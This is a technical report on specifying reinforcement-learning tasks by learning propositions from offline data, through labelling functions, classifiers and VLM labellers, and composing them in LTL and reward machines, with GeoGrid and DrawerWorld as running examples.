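# Specifying reinforcement learning tasks by learning propositions from offline data and composing them in formal languages

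## What it means to specify a task by composing propositions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a program in a simulated world learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The reward function defines the task. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* that someone "must program those rewards functions", even for an agent that acts in the real world. For each new task, the designer therefore normally has to write another reward function, build a success detector (a program that checks whether the agent has finished) or record demonstrations for the agent to imitate.

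Writing code to check a proposition can be easy in a simulator. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues) cites BabyAI, a benchmark of simple instructions where the simulator can check whether the agent has gone to the red ball. The same check is hard to write for a robot that sees only camera pixels. Even with good sensors, the work adds up. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that must come within a set distance of an object and confirm that its identifier is H123 and that it weighs less than 10 units. The designer typically writes one piece of code to check the distance and another to look up the identifier and weight in an inventory database, and this code probably does not carry over to the next task.

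Composition spreads this effort over many tasks. The designer chooses a small, fixed set of yes/no statements about the world, and the agent learns once to tell when each one is true. Each later task is an expression that combines these statements, and the agent computes its own reward from that expression. Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) built a complete method on this idea, and this report uses their gridworld as its example from here on.

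### The environment, the agent and the data

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a, s′), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

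A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. One full run, or episode, produces a trajectory ⟨s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …⟩, and the part up to time t is the history hₜ. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.97, which Li and colleagues use in their gridworld, a reward of 1 at step 20 contributes about 0.54 to the return, so solving the task sooner gives a higher return. Offline data are trajectories recorded beforehand. A learner can reuse them any number of times, but they don't show what an untried action would have done.

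The gridworld, which Li and colleagues call GeoGrid, has 8 by 8 cells and six objects: a triangle and a circle in each of red, green and blue. The objects take new random positions at the start of every episode. A state is an image-like array of 8 × 8 × 6 numbers that encodes the agent's location and the colour and shape in each cell.

### Propositions and the labelling function

A proposition is a named statement about the current state that is either true or false. GeoGrid has five: red, green, blue, triangle and circle. Each describes the agent's own cell, so "red" is true when the agent stands on a red object, not whenever the grid contains one.

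The labelling function L : S → 2^AP connects these names to the environment by mapping each state to the set of propositions that hold there. AP is the set of all propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all its subsets. L returns {red, triangle} on the red triangle and the empty set on an empty cell. Five propositions have 32 subsets, but only seven can occur in this grid, one for each object and one for empty cells. Some papers define L over a step (s, a, s′), so that a proposition can describe an event as well as a condition. L* denotes the true labelling function, and L̂ denotes one that the agent has learned.

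Without a labelling function, a task description gives the structure of a task but not the meaning of its propositions. In an earlier version of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a boss who tells an employee to get the "dax" and then throw away the "blick". The employee understands the order of the two steps but still cannot start. Grounding links such words to the observations in which they apply.

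### Two languages for tasks

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language that adds operators for time to the "and", "or" and "not" of propositional logic. Its formulas are true or false of a trace, that is, a sequence of truth assignments σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … such as the labelling function produces along a trajectory. Two operators suffice to define the rest:

- X φ ("next") holds at time t if φ holds at time t + 1.
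- φ U ψ ("until") holds at time t if ψ holds at t or some later time, and φ holds at every step from t until then.

"Eventually φ", or F φ, abbreviates "true U φ", and "always φ", or G φ, abbreviates "not eventually not φ". In the gridworld, G ¬triangle forbids triangles for the whole episode, while ¬blue U red demands a red object and forbids blue ones before it. The instruction "go to the red triangle, then the green triangle, then the blue triangle" becomes

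F((red ∧ triangle) ∧ F((green ∧ triangle) ∧ F(blue ∧ triangle))).

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, the other language, in 2018 to show the agent the structure of its reward function. Designers usually gave the agent this function as a black box, but knowing its structure can speed up learning. In their example, an office robot fetches coffee and then delivers it. An agent that can see these two stages can learn them separately. The original machine emitted a whole reward function at each step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) cleaned up the definition, added terminal states and described a simple variant that emits a number instead.

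Li and colleagues use the simple variant, in which a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, AP, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the state in which every episode begins, F is the set of terminal states, which end the episode, and AP is the set of propositions. (This F is not the LTL operator "eventually".) The transition function δᵤ : U × 2^AP → U takes the current machine state and truth assignment and returns the next machine state. The reward function δᵣ : U × 2^AP → ℝ takes the same two inputs and returns the reward for the step.

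The machine for the three triangles has four states in a row. It starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when "red" and "triangle" are both true, then to u₂ when "green" and "triangle" are both true, and finally to the terminal state u₃ when "blue" and "triangle" are both true. Until the next condition is met, it stays in its current state. The transition to u₃ gives a reward of 1, and all others give 0. Suppose the agent visits the green triangle, the red triangle, the red circle, the green triangle and the blue triangle. The machine stays in u₀ on the first visit, moves to u₁ on the second, stays there on the third, and then moves to u₂ and u₃, so visiting an object too early only delays the agent.

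Small changes to the machine give other tasks over the same five propositions. If the last transition leads back to u₀ instead of ending the episode, the agent can earn the reward repeatedly. In a task that does not require triangles, they can be made a hazard by adding a transition from every state to a terminal state, taken with reward −1 when "triangle" is true. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordered lists of K events from a vocabulary of M alone give M^K tasks, or 216 for three stops among six objects. Without the machines, a designer might write a separate reward for each task, but the machines can all reuse the same few propositions.

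Reward machines can express every formula of LTL over finite traces and every Markovian reward, for which one machine state is enough. But their memory is finite, so they cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a certain state.

### Why the reward depends on history

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for stepping onto the blue triangle if it has already visited the red triangle and then the green one, and 0 otherwise. The objects, the agent's position and its last move can be identical in both cases, so no function R(s, a, s′) gives the right reward.

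*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 12 by 9 grid that represents an office. The agent starts at cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and goes down twice to the office at (4, 4), where it receives a reward of 1. If it had skipped the coffee and gone straight down, it would have entered the same cell by the same last move and received nothing. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the state contains everything relevant to the reward, but here the reward also depends on whether the agent visited the coffee machine earlier.

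The machine state supplies the missing information. In the gridworld, u₂ means "red and green are done, blue remains", and an agent that enters the blue triangle while the machine is in u₂ always earns 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues formalize this by defining a new MDP whose states are pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. The environment state changes with the original probabilities P(s′ | s, a), and the machine state then updates to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)). The reward depends only on the current pair and what happens next, so it is Markovian again, and any policy earns the same expected return in the new process as in the original one with its machine. Ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning then apply without change. The policy takes the form π(a | s, u), and the state space is larger, three times as large for the three-triangle task, not counting the terminal state.

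That update uses the labelling function, so an agent can track u only if it can tell which propositions are true. A single mistake, such as taking a red circle for the red triangle, can make the agent's record of its progress wrong for the rest of the episode.

### Who supplies the labelling function

In most of this literature, a programmer writes the labelling function L, which determines which propositions are true at each step. The 2018 algorithm for reward machines took L as an input. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues), which trains one policy to follow many LTL instructions, assumed that an event detector was available to connect the environment to the logic. Li and colleagues found that "nearly all" deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages assume such an evaluator, and that the few exceptions they knew of relied on an external reward signal instead.

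The assumption persists in work from 2026, and researchers disagree about how much it matters. Zoellner and colleagues assume a known labelling function and consider labels such as "the light is on" readily available from simulators and perception systems. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, call the assumption unrealistic. Parac and colleagues regard it as a key limitation of most methods that learn reward machines, because real sensors make errors and incorrect labels can produce a wrong machine. Both positions seem right for their own settings, since the state of a switch can be read directly from a simulator but has to be inferred from a camera's pixels.

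Olivieri and colleagues object instead that a black-box labelling function is prone to error and makes the formula that uses it harder to interpret. They replace propositions with arithmetic conditions that a general-purpose solver can evaluate, which removes the need for hand-written code when the state already consists of named quantities such as position and weight. It is less clear how this would help with images, where learning the propositions from data seems more natural.

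### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

Descriptions of this work often use the word "unsupervised", which can mean without external rewards, without expert demonstrations, or without proposition labels. Ground-Compose-Reinforce uses proposition labels but no external rewards or expert demonstrations. Other recent methods use a different combination of the three.

| Method | Task reward from outside | Demonstrations | Proposition labels |
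|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | Not required | Yes, on the stored trajectories |
| Pannacci and colleagues | Yes: 1, −1 or 0 | No | No |
| Zoellner and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, in training and while acting |

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Li and colleagues use "fully unsupervised RL for new RM tasks" to describe the phase after a task arrives. By then the agent has learned from a grounding dataset, a fixed set of trajectories in which each state is labeled with the propositions that are true in it. Once the task arrives, the agent can act in the environment without limit, but nobody tells it whether a proposition such as "red" is true or whether it has succeeded.

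The labels in the experiments came from a handcrafted labelling function, though the agent could not consult it while learning a task. Li and colleagues suggest crowdsourced annotation or self-supervised learning as sources of labels in practice, but their experiments test neither. The gridworld data came from random actions, but in a second environment a person steered a simulated robotic arm through generic movements such as opening drawers and lifting boxes. This is a kind of human guidance, although nobody demonstrated the hardest of the later tasks.

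### A new reward is not yet a new behaviour

"Zero-shot" can refer to tasking, where the agent obtains the reward for a new task without new labels or demonstrations, or to execution, where it acts on the new task without further training. Ground-Compose-Reinforce offers only zero-shot tasking. Once someone writes down the machine for the three triangles, the agent can score its own attempts, but its policy starts untrained, and Li and colleagues trained it for 2.5 million steps on this task. They describe their setting as "RL-in-the-loop" and leave zero-shot execution to future work.

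Vaezipoor and colleagues aim for zero-shot execution by training a single policy on many formulas in advance. Pannacci and colleagues do the same without a given labelling function. Zoellner and colleagues learn short behaviours from demonstrations and let an automaton choose among them at run time. All three need training tasks or demonstrations before the task is known, while Ground-Compose-Reinforce needs the agent to practise afterwards. Which approach is more practical depends on how many tasks the agent will face and how difficult it is to let it practise.

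In practice, what the agent trains on is a surrogate task, with the same environment and the same machine but with L̂ in place of L*. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the propositions, collect trajectories and label their states.
2. Train the labelling function L̂ on these data.
3. Write the task as an LTL formula or a reward machine, and compute its reward from the output of L̂.
4. If random actions almost never change a proposition, add a shaping reward that measures progress towards single propositions.
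5. Train a policy on the pairs ⟨s, u⟩, or reuse skills that the agent already has.
6. Compare the return that the agent perceives with the true return, and trace any gap to the propositions behind it.
7. Establish which further tasks and situations the learned propositions can support.

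## Collecting trajectories and training proposition classifiers

Before collecting any data, the designer must choose a list of propositions. The labels, the classifier and every later task use this list, so a task cannot include a condition that is missing from it.

### Choosing the propositions

Li and colleagues' second environment, DrawerWorld, adapts the robotics benchmark Meta-World. A simulated arm with a gripper can handle two drawers and three boxes, coloured red, green and blue. Of the eleven propositions, two state whether each drawer is open, three whether the robot is lifting each box, and six whether a particular box is in a particular drawer. No task built from these propositions can require a box to be on top of a drawer, although the stored trajectories contain that situation. To add a proposition for this, the designer would need new labels and a retrained classifier, but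 probably no new trajectories.

The classifier's input must also contain enough information to decide each proposition. In DrawerWorld, the input consists of numbers such as the objects' positions, so it includes the position of an object inside a closed drawer, whereas a camera would show only the drawer's front. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses images and handles a similar case with the rule that the cube is inside the drawer if it is not visible. This works because the scene has no other hiding place. In another *RM-VLM* environment, the propositions are events, such as "a red object was just picked up". One image can't show an event, so the classifier compares two consecutive frames.

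A large language model (LLM) can draft the list. Parac and Ardon gave Google's Gemma-4-31B the descriptions of all tasks in an environment and asked for a shared set of propositions. They told it to avoid counting and pairs of propositions that negate each other, and to include exactly the distinctions that the tasks make. In every run, the resulting list could express all the propositions that the tasks required. For GeoGrid, the model named the six objects instead of three colours and two shapes. Either list can describe every cell of this grid, but "red" is true on two objects and "red triangle" on only one, so the list of colours and shapes yields more positive examples per proposition. The model had the task descriptions, however, whereas a designer who wants to reuse the propositions for future tasks has to guess what those tasks will mention.

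### Gathering the trajectories

For GeoGrid, Li and colleagues recorded 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps each, in which the agent moved at random. For DrawerWorld, they recorded 350 hand-operated trajectories of varying length, each starting from a random configuration of drawers and boxes. Besides ordinary handling of drawers and boxes, the recordings include deliberate failures, such as missing a grip, dropping a box on the way or pulling a drawer beyond its limit, and actions unrelated to any later task, such as throwing a box off the table. The failures are useful for training a classifier because a gripper closed just beside a box looks much like one lifting it, but the labels differ.

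No DrawerWorld trajectory involves sustained handling of more than one box, though in a few the robot bumps into a second box while moving the first. Li and colleagues imposed this limit so that they could later test the agent on tasks with several boxes. Someone who only wants a good classifier has no reason to copy the limit.

Their condition for success is that the learned labelling function L̂ comes close to the true one, L*. For this, they write, the data should cover the state space sufficiently but need not cover the space of possible trajectories. L̂ labels one state at a time, so to recognize the steps of "red triangle, then green triangle, then blue triangle", it needs examples of the agent standing on each object. These can come in any order and from any number of episodes, because the reward machine specifies the order. Only about 4% of the random GeoGrid trajectories complete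 this sequence, and no DrawerWorld trajectory picks up the red, blue and green boxes in turn, but both datasets contain each separate event.

The training data can cover only a small part of the state space. The GeoGrid data contain about 500,000 states, but six objects and an agent on 64 cells can be arranged in more than three trillion ways. To train the classifier, the data must include states where each proposition is true and states where it is false, in surroundings varied enough to rule out coincidences. If the red box always started in the left drawer, for example, a network could learn to report "red box in left drawer" whenever that drawer was closed. Random starting layouts break such links, and Li and colleagues say they use them for state coverage.

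Random actions are enough in the grid because the agent can make any proposition true within a few steps. Assuming that a move into a wall leaves the agent in place, a random walker spends equal time in all cells in the long run, so it stands on a red object in 2 of 64 states, or about 3%. The dataset therefore has roughly 15,600 positive examples of "red", or about 240 per grid cell.

A robot arm that moves at random will almost never reach a box, grip it and lift it, so "lifted" would be false in nearly every recorded state. Li and colleagues call this propositional sparsity. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2024) rejected random data for the 256 simulated tasks in *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* because a random policy "would never even grasp the object". They instead trained an agent on each task for a million steps and stored everything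 it did. Only about 1% of these trajectories succeed, but together they cover the various stages of the task. However, the agents learned from hand-designed rewards for reaching, grasping, lifting and approaching the target, so a human operator seems a better source of trajectories for a method meant to work without such rewards.

A script can also steer the agent towards rare states. Parac and Ardon, in their version of GeoGrid, used a policy that takes the shortest path to a useful object with probability 0.7 and otherwise moves at random. "Red" is true in 5.5% of the resulting frames, and they needed only 1,000 episodes. But such a script requires the objects' locations, which are easy to get in a simulator and much harder to get elsewhere.

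### Who or what supplies the labels

Li and colleagues labelled both datasets with simulator code. Once someone has written a function for each proposition, labelling another million states takes almost no extra work. Code makes no random mistakes, but it can contain bad definitions, such as a badly chosen height above which a box counts as lifted. An LLM can write some of this code. *ARM-FM* (2025) introduces a way to generate reward machines from natural language. According to Parac and Ardon, it also labels with code, building its labelling functions from the environment's source code. A physical robot has no simulator to query, so it needs another source of labels.

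Human annotators are the obvious source of labels. Hussing and colleagues point out that image labels are easy to crowdsource, while rewards for reinforcement learning are not. Propositions seem closer to image labels, since anyone can look at a picture and say whether a drawer is open, but few people could assign a consistent number to a half-finished grasp. However, five answers for each of 500,000 GeoGrid states make 2.5 million answers, which would take about 1,400 hours at two seconds each. Annotators could save most of this time by watching a video and marking only the moments when a proposition changes. Their mistakes would then probably cluster around those moments, because people will disagree about the exact frame in which a box leaves the table.

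Pretrained models are cheaper than human labellers, and most recent work on labelling concerns them. In *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning*, Pouplin, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2024) present TEDUO, which starts from unlabelled transitions and a separate list of goals in plain English. They ask an LLM whether a given state achieves a given goal. A goal in TEDUO is a set of states, so it is formally a proposition. In BabyAI they used 800,000 transitions and 500 training goals, which would require up to 400 million questions. To avoid most of these, they trained small neural networks to predict the LLM's answers and used the networks to label the data. The networks' labels matched the environment's true rewards with close to 100% accuracy.

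TEDUO then computes a policy for each goal from the labelled data and fine-tunes a language model, Llama-3-8B, on the resulting action sequences. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 65% of attempts on training goals in training environments and 45% on new goals in new environments, compared with 17% for the same model without fine-tuning. These rates depend on much more than the labels, but they show that a useful policy can be learned from data that no person has labelled.

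The method requires states that can be expressed as text and someone who knows the environment and the data well enough to propose goals that the trajectories actually reach. Pouplin and colleagues consider only goals that a single state can satisfy and leave temporal logic to future work. Their goals follow patterns such as "go to the {color} {object}", so many of the 500 goals reuse the same few words. Labelling the colours and object types once and combining them in formulas would presumably take far fewer questions.

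For images, the corresponding tool is a vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about pictures. Several robot planning systems already use one in this way. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) turns each predicate (the planning literature's word for a proposition about particular objects) into a query with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", and treats "unknown" as false. *Seeing is Believing* (2025) keeps "unknown" as a third value, for questions such as whether a drawer is empty. Keeping "unknown" looks safer for a grounding dataset, because the designer can leave unknown labels out of the training loss, whereas an incorrect "false" label teaches the classifier something wrong. Most systems don't record this uncertainty. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) observes that they typically commit to a single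 VLM output.

Parac and Ardon provide the most direct test for reward machines, since GeoGrid is one of their three environments. The others are a first-person view of a room where the agent picks up coloured boxes and balls, and a robot scene with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. In GeoGrid and the robot scene, they asked Gemma-4-31B about one proposition at a time and included two reference images, one where the proposition holds and one where it does not. They then trained a small network to reproduce the answers, as in TEDUO. The table gives precision, the share of "true" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of frames where the proposition holds that the labeller marks "true".

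| Proposition | Frames where true | VLM: precision / recall | Small network: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: circle | 4.3% | 88.5% / 98.7% | 100% / 100% |
| GeoGrid: triangle | 11.4% | 96.7% / 98.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Room: red object just picked up | 0.9% | 99.2% / 98.3% | 99.6% / 99.0% |
| Robot: cube in drawer | 17.0% | 97.8% / 98.4% | 97.2% / 98.0% |
| Robot: drawer open | 31.9% | 56.3% / 90.1% | 64.2% / 96.5% |
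| Robot: window fully open | 36.1% | 42.8% / 40.3% | 41.4% / 37.6% |

The VLM's labels for a fully open window are only slightly better than chance. They are right 43% of the time, compared with 36% for random guessing. The problem seems to be the visual boundary between partly and fully open rather than rarity, since the pickup events are the rarest propositions in the table and among the most accurate. To label pickups, Parac and Ardon showed the model the whole episode, asked in which frame each object disappears, and moved the answer to the nearest recorded pickup action within four frames. *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark for planning from images, similarly found that in household scenes even the best models it tested stay below 90% accuracy on "open", "next to" and "reachable", but do better on better-defined predicates such as "holding" and "inside". A stronger model may narrow this gap,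 but a designer can also avoid part of the problem by choosing propositions with clear visual criteria.

Training a small network on the VLM's answers removes scattered mistakes but reproduces consistent ones, as with the window. The perfect scores in GeoGrid also need some caution, because the network could have memorized the most frequent answer for each image. This version of the grid has only ten fixed layouts, so there are at most 640 different images, and the network saw each about 73 times on average. In the original GeoGrid, where the objects take new positions in every episode, it would have to generalize. Still, policies that Parac and Ardon trained with these labels matched policies trained with true labels on all four GeoGrid tasks.

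Labelling took about 30 GPU-hours for GeoGrid, 70 for the robot scene, where the VLM processed only every tenth frame, and 125 for the room. This is a small burden compared with hundreds of hours of human work. On current evidence, simulator code is the best source of labels when it is available. Otherwise, a VLM is a sensible first choice for visually clear propositions, with people labelling the ones it gets wrong.

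### Training the classifier

Once the labels exist, learning L̂ is ordinary supervised learning. Li and colleagues train one network per environment, with an output for each proposition (five in GeoGrid and eleven in DrawerWorld). The GeoGrid network has two convolutional layers, which suit image-like input, followed by a hidden layer of 128 units. The DrawerWorld network has a single hidden layer of 1,600 units.

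For a state s, the network computes a probability qₚ(s) for each proposition p. Let yₚ be 1 if p is true in s and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes the binary cross-entropy

−Σₚ [yₚ log qₚ(s) + (1 − yₚ) log(1 − qₚ(s))],

averaged over the labelled states. If "red" is true and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, this adds about 0.1 to the loss. A probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. To obtain a set of true propositions, the agent then applies a threshold to each probability, commonly 0.5. The loss does not depend on where the labels come from. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) uses it with truth values from a symbolic model that the system has itself learned from image transitions, and other methods infer the truth values from task rewards.

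Li and colleagues held out 10% of the trajectories to tune the batch size, the learning rate, a penalty on large weights and the number of passes through the data, in that order. They then retrained the network on all the trajectories, using 10 passes for GeoGrid and 100 for DrawerWorld. Each of their models took at most 30 minutes to train on the stored data with one GPU.

They held out whole trajectories, which matters because neighbouring states in a trajectory are almost identical. If a random split put one state in the training set and the next in the held-out set, the network could score well by memorising the training states. Retraining on all the data makes good use of a small dataset, but it leaves no unseen trajectories for testing the final classifier. A designer who needs trustworthy error rates should therefore set aside a third group of trajectories and not use it for training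 or tuning.

### Checking each proposition

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects a rare proposition. A classifier that never predicts "red" would be about 97% accurate on the random GeoGrid data. Accuracy can also mislead for common propositions. The VLM's labels for the open window are 59% accurate, but answering "no" every time would be 64% accurate.

Each proposition's precision, recall and false-positive rate are more informative. The false-positive rate is the share of states where the proposition is false but the classifier marks it as true. A rate of 1% produces about one false positive per 100-step episode, and a single false positive can advance the reward machine. When Parac and Ardon flipped 0.5% of the labels in a GeoGrid task that requires visiting all six objects, the agent's record of its progress went wrong in 15% of episodes. *SkillWrapper*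 (2025) reports that robot planning is similarly sensitive, since one flipped predicate can make a plan fail.

These rates are hard to interpret without the number of examples behind them. Even if a classifier detects all of 300 independent positive examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. Consecutive frames of one lifted box are far from independent, so it is better to count separate events. Ten percent of the DrawerWorld data is 35 trajectories, and since each involves sustained handling of at most one box, an even split would leave about a dozen for each of the three "lifted" propositions. That is enough to reveal a broken classifier, but not to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 5% one.

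Impossible combinations of propositions reveal some classifier errors without any labels. The network predicts each proposition separately, so it can output "red" without a shape, or "red" and "green" together. In GeoGrid, only seven combinations can occur, so any other output is a mistake. In DrawerWorld, an output that places a box in both drawers would be a similar warning sign.

Even when a pretrained model labels the data, some reliable labels are still needed. Parac and Ardon use a small set of trajectories with true labels to estimate the VLM's error rates. In *SkillWrapper* the VLM generates the predicates, so no true values exist in advance and the researchers had to compare its answers with the images by hand. Checking only the frames that the classifier marks as true finds its false positives but none of its false negatives, and if a proposition holds in 1% of frames, a random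 sample of 1,000 contains only about ten positives. It is more efficient to label complete trajectories in which the event is known to happen, for instance because the robot's operator noted each successful lift, along with some in which the robot tried and failed.

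## Learning propositions from task rewards instead of labels

Simulator code, human annotators and VLMs label individual states. Without such labels, an agent can learn the propositions from the reward for a whole task, provided it knows the formula or automaton behind that reward. Suppose the task is "pickaxe, then door" and the agent receives a reward of 1 on the fifth step. The agent must then be at a door in the fifth state, and must have been at a pickaxe in at least one of the four earlier states. One episode is not enough to tell which, but many episodes together can narrow it down.

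The environment, or a person watching, still has to detect pickaxes and doors to give this reward. The approach therefore suits cases where someone can tell that a task is finished but cannot practically label every state.

### Neural Reward Machines

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) builds a training method on this idea. The test environment is a small grid inspired by Minecraft, with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. The agent receives either its coordinates or an image of the grid. It is given the task's automaton but no description of what the items look like.

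The method assumes that exactly one symbol is true at each step, with an extra symbol for an empty cell. In GeoGrid, "red" and "triangle" can hold together, so the designer would have to turn the seven possible combinations into seven separate symbols. The network would then learn "red triangle" and "red circle" as unrelated classes, without sharing what it learns about "red" between them. DrawerWorld's eleven propositions could give up to 2,048 such symbols, although most would never occur.

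The prediction of the reward works as follows:

1. A neural network, the symbol grounder, maps the observation sₜ to a vector pₜ with one probability for each symbol.
2. The automaton keeps a vector qₜ with one probability for each machine state and updates it by qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] (qₜ₋₁ Mᵢ). The matrix Mᵢ has a 1 in row u and column u′ if symbol i moves the machine from u to u′, and a 0 otherwise.
3. A second matrix, Mᵣ, assigns a reward to each machine state, so qₜMᵣ gives a probability for each possible reward.
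4. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the rewards that the agent actually received.

The known task determines the matrices, so training changes only the grounder. For "pickaxe, then door", the machine has three states, u₀, u₁ and u₂, and only u₂ gives a reward of 1. If the grounder gives "pickaxe" a probability of 0.6 at the first step and "door" a probability of 0.5 at the second, the probability of having reached u₂ is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the agent received the reward, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, and gradient descent raises both probabilities. If it received no reward, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, and gradient descent lowers them. An ordinary reward machine takes a single definite symbol at each step, so a small change in the grounder's weights would usually leave the predicted reward the same, and the gradient would be zero.

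Umili and colleagues alternate this training with ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy receives the observation and qₜ, the current estimate of the machine state. After every 120 episodes, the grounder trains for up to 100 passes over the recorded states and rewards. Early in training, the grounder's estimates are almost random, so the policy has an unreliable record of its progress. As the policy visits more of the grid, the grounder gets better data and its estimates improve, which helps the policy.

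The training signal is weak when the reward comes only at the end of an episode. One of the tasks is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, which requires a machine with eight states, one for each set of items already visited. The grounder would learn almost nothing from a failed episode, and from a successful one only that the last state contains one of the three items. Umili and colleagues therefore used a denser reward that rises as the machine gets closer to its final state. The reward has four levels in this task, so it effectively indicates how many of the three items the agent has visited. Whoever supplies such a reward has to track the true machine state throughout the episode, which is considerably more work than judging the outcome.

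On eight tasks with five runs each, the method earned more reward in training than a recurrent network, which has to learn what to remember from rewards alone, and less than a reward machine with the true labelling function. It came close to the reward machine, especially when the agent saw coordinates. However, the items never moved, and Pannacci and colleagues point out that with a fixed layout, grounding a symbol is as trivial as recognizing one image.

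### Which propositions a reward can identify

The agent can learn only those distinctions that affect its reward. For example, the task "eventually a and eventually b", or F a ∧ F b, where a is the pickaxe and b is the door, can be completed by visiting the two in either order. A grounder that calls every pickaxe a door and every door a pickaxe therefore predicts the same rewards as a correct one, and no amount of data from this task can distinguish them.

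For the task "a, then b", or F(a ∧ F b), where a is a pickaxe and b is a door, a single successful episode is enough to detect the swap. The agent receives its reward on arriving at a door, but the swapped grounder labels that state a pickaxe. A pickaxe can never complete the sequence, so the grounder predicts no reward at that step.

The swap does no harm in the task F a ∧ F b, since the agent still visits both items, but it can cause errors when the propositions are reused. Given the new task "pickaxe, then door", the agent would go to the door and then the pickaxe, and its reward machine would mark the task as complete. A high reward on the training task therefore does not show that the propositions will work in other tasks.

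Umili and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a mapping from symbols to symbols, other than the identity, that leaves the formula's output unchanged on the available data. A shortcut is unremovable if it leaves the output unchanged on every possible sequence of symbols. With five symbols there are 5⁵ = 3,125 mappings, and Umili and colleagues counted how many of them, including the correct one, preserve the reward of each task. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) gives a long introduction to reasoning shortcuts.

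| Task | Mappings that preserve the reward | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ F b | 54 | 2 ways to name a and b × 3³ for the three unused symbols |
| F(a ∧ F b) | 27 | 1 × 3³ |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | 24 | 6 ways to name a, b and c × 2² for the two unused symbols |
| F(a ∧ F b) ∧ F c | 4 | 1 × 2² |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d | 8 | 2 ways to name a and b × 2² for the two forbidden symbols |

The factors show that the total number of mappings is a poor guide to whether a task is suitable for grounding. "a, then b" has 27 mappings, but they differ only in symbols that the task never mentions, so both a and b are determined. "Visit a, b and c" has only 24 but determines none of its three symbols. In the last row, the grounder can also give c and d the same name, because touching either one ends in failure. It could then not support a later task that forbids c but requires d.

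Umili and colleagues prove that longer sequences can only eliminate mappings, so the count at any finite length is an upper bound on the number that remain. They also prove that, under two conditions, extending a sequence cannot eliminate any more mappings, which lets their algorithm stop. The algorithm takes about a second or less per formula, compared with roughly four to eleven minutes for checking every mapping. They do not prove that a grounder will find the correct mapping when it is the only one left. Training could still fail because the agent rarely reaches some items or because gradient descent settles on a poor solution.

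### Training on many formulas

If the agent trains on several formulas with the same grounder, a wrong mapping goes undetected only if it preserves the reward of every formula. "Visit a and b" allows a and b to be swapped, but adding the task "visit a and c" rules this out, because the swap would turn it into "visit b and c". Together, these two unordered tasks determine a, b and c, which neither does alone. Only 4 of the 3,125 mappings remain, and they differ in how they name the two unused symbols.

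By the same reasoning, even many formulas cannot determine a symbol that none of them mentions, or two symbols that always appear in interchangeable roles, for example only in the expression "a or b". A designer can look for such cases before training by checking whether any exchange of symbols leaves the meaning of the whole list of formulas unchanged.

Pannacci and colleagues (February 2026) tested multi-task training. They trained one grounder and one LTL policy on the same experience, using a fixed set of 10,000 formulas. Each formula had its own automaton, but all the automata shared the grounder. The reward was sparse: 1 when the agent satisfied the formula, −1 when it made satisfaction impossible, and 0 otherwise. They attribute the method's success without dense rewards to the structure that multiple tasks provide. They measured the grounder's accuracy directly, but did not count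 the remaining shortcuts or prove that none were left.

Short formulas probably account for part of the success. The training distribution includes formulas as simple as "eventually a". When the agent receives the reward for this task, the last state is a positive example of a and all the earlier states are negative ones, which is the same information a labeller would give. In the task "avoid a until b", a reward of 1 shows that b is true in the last state, and a reward of −1 shows that a is. Each longer formula is less informative, but the grounder may already recognize most of its symbols by the time training reaches it.

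The grounder trains only on informative episodes, which are those with a nonzero reward and those with no reward even though the grounder's labels implied that the task had ended. In the second group, at least one label must be wrong.

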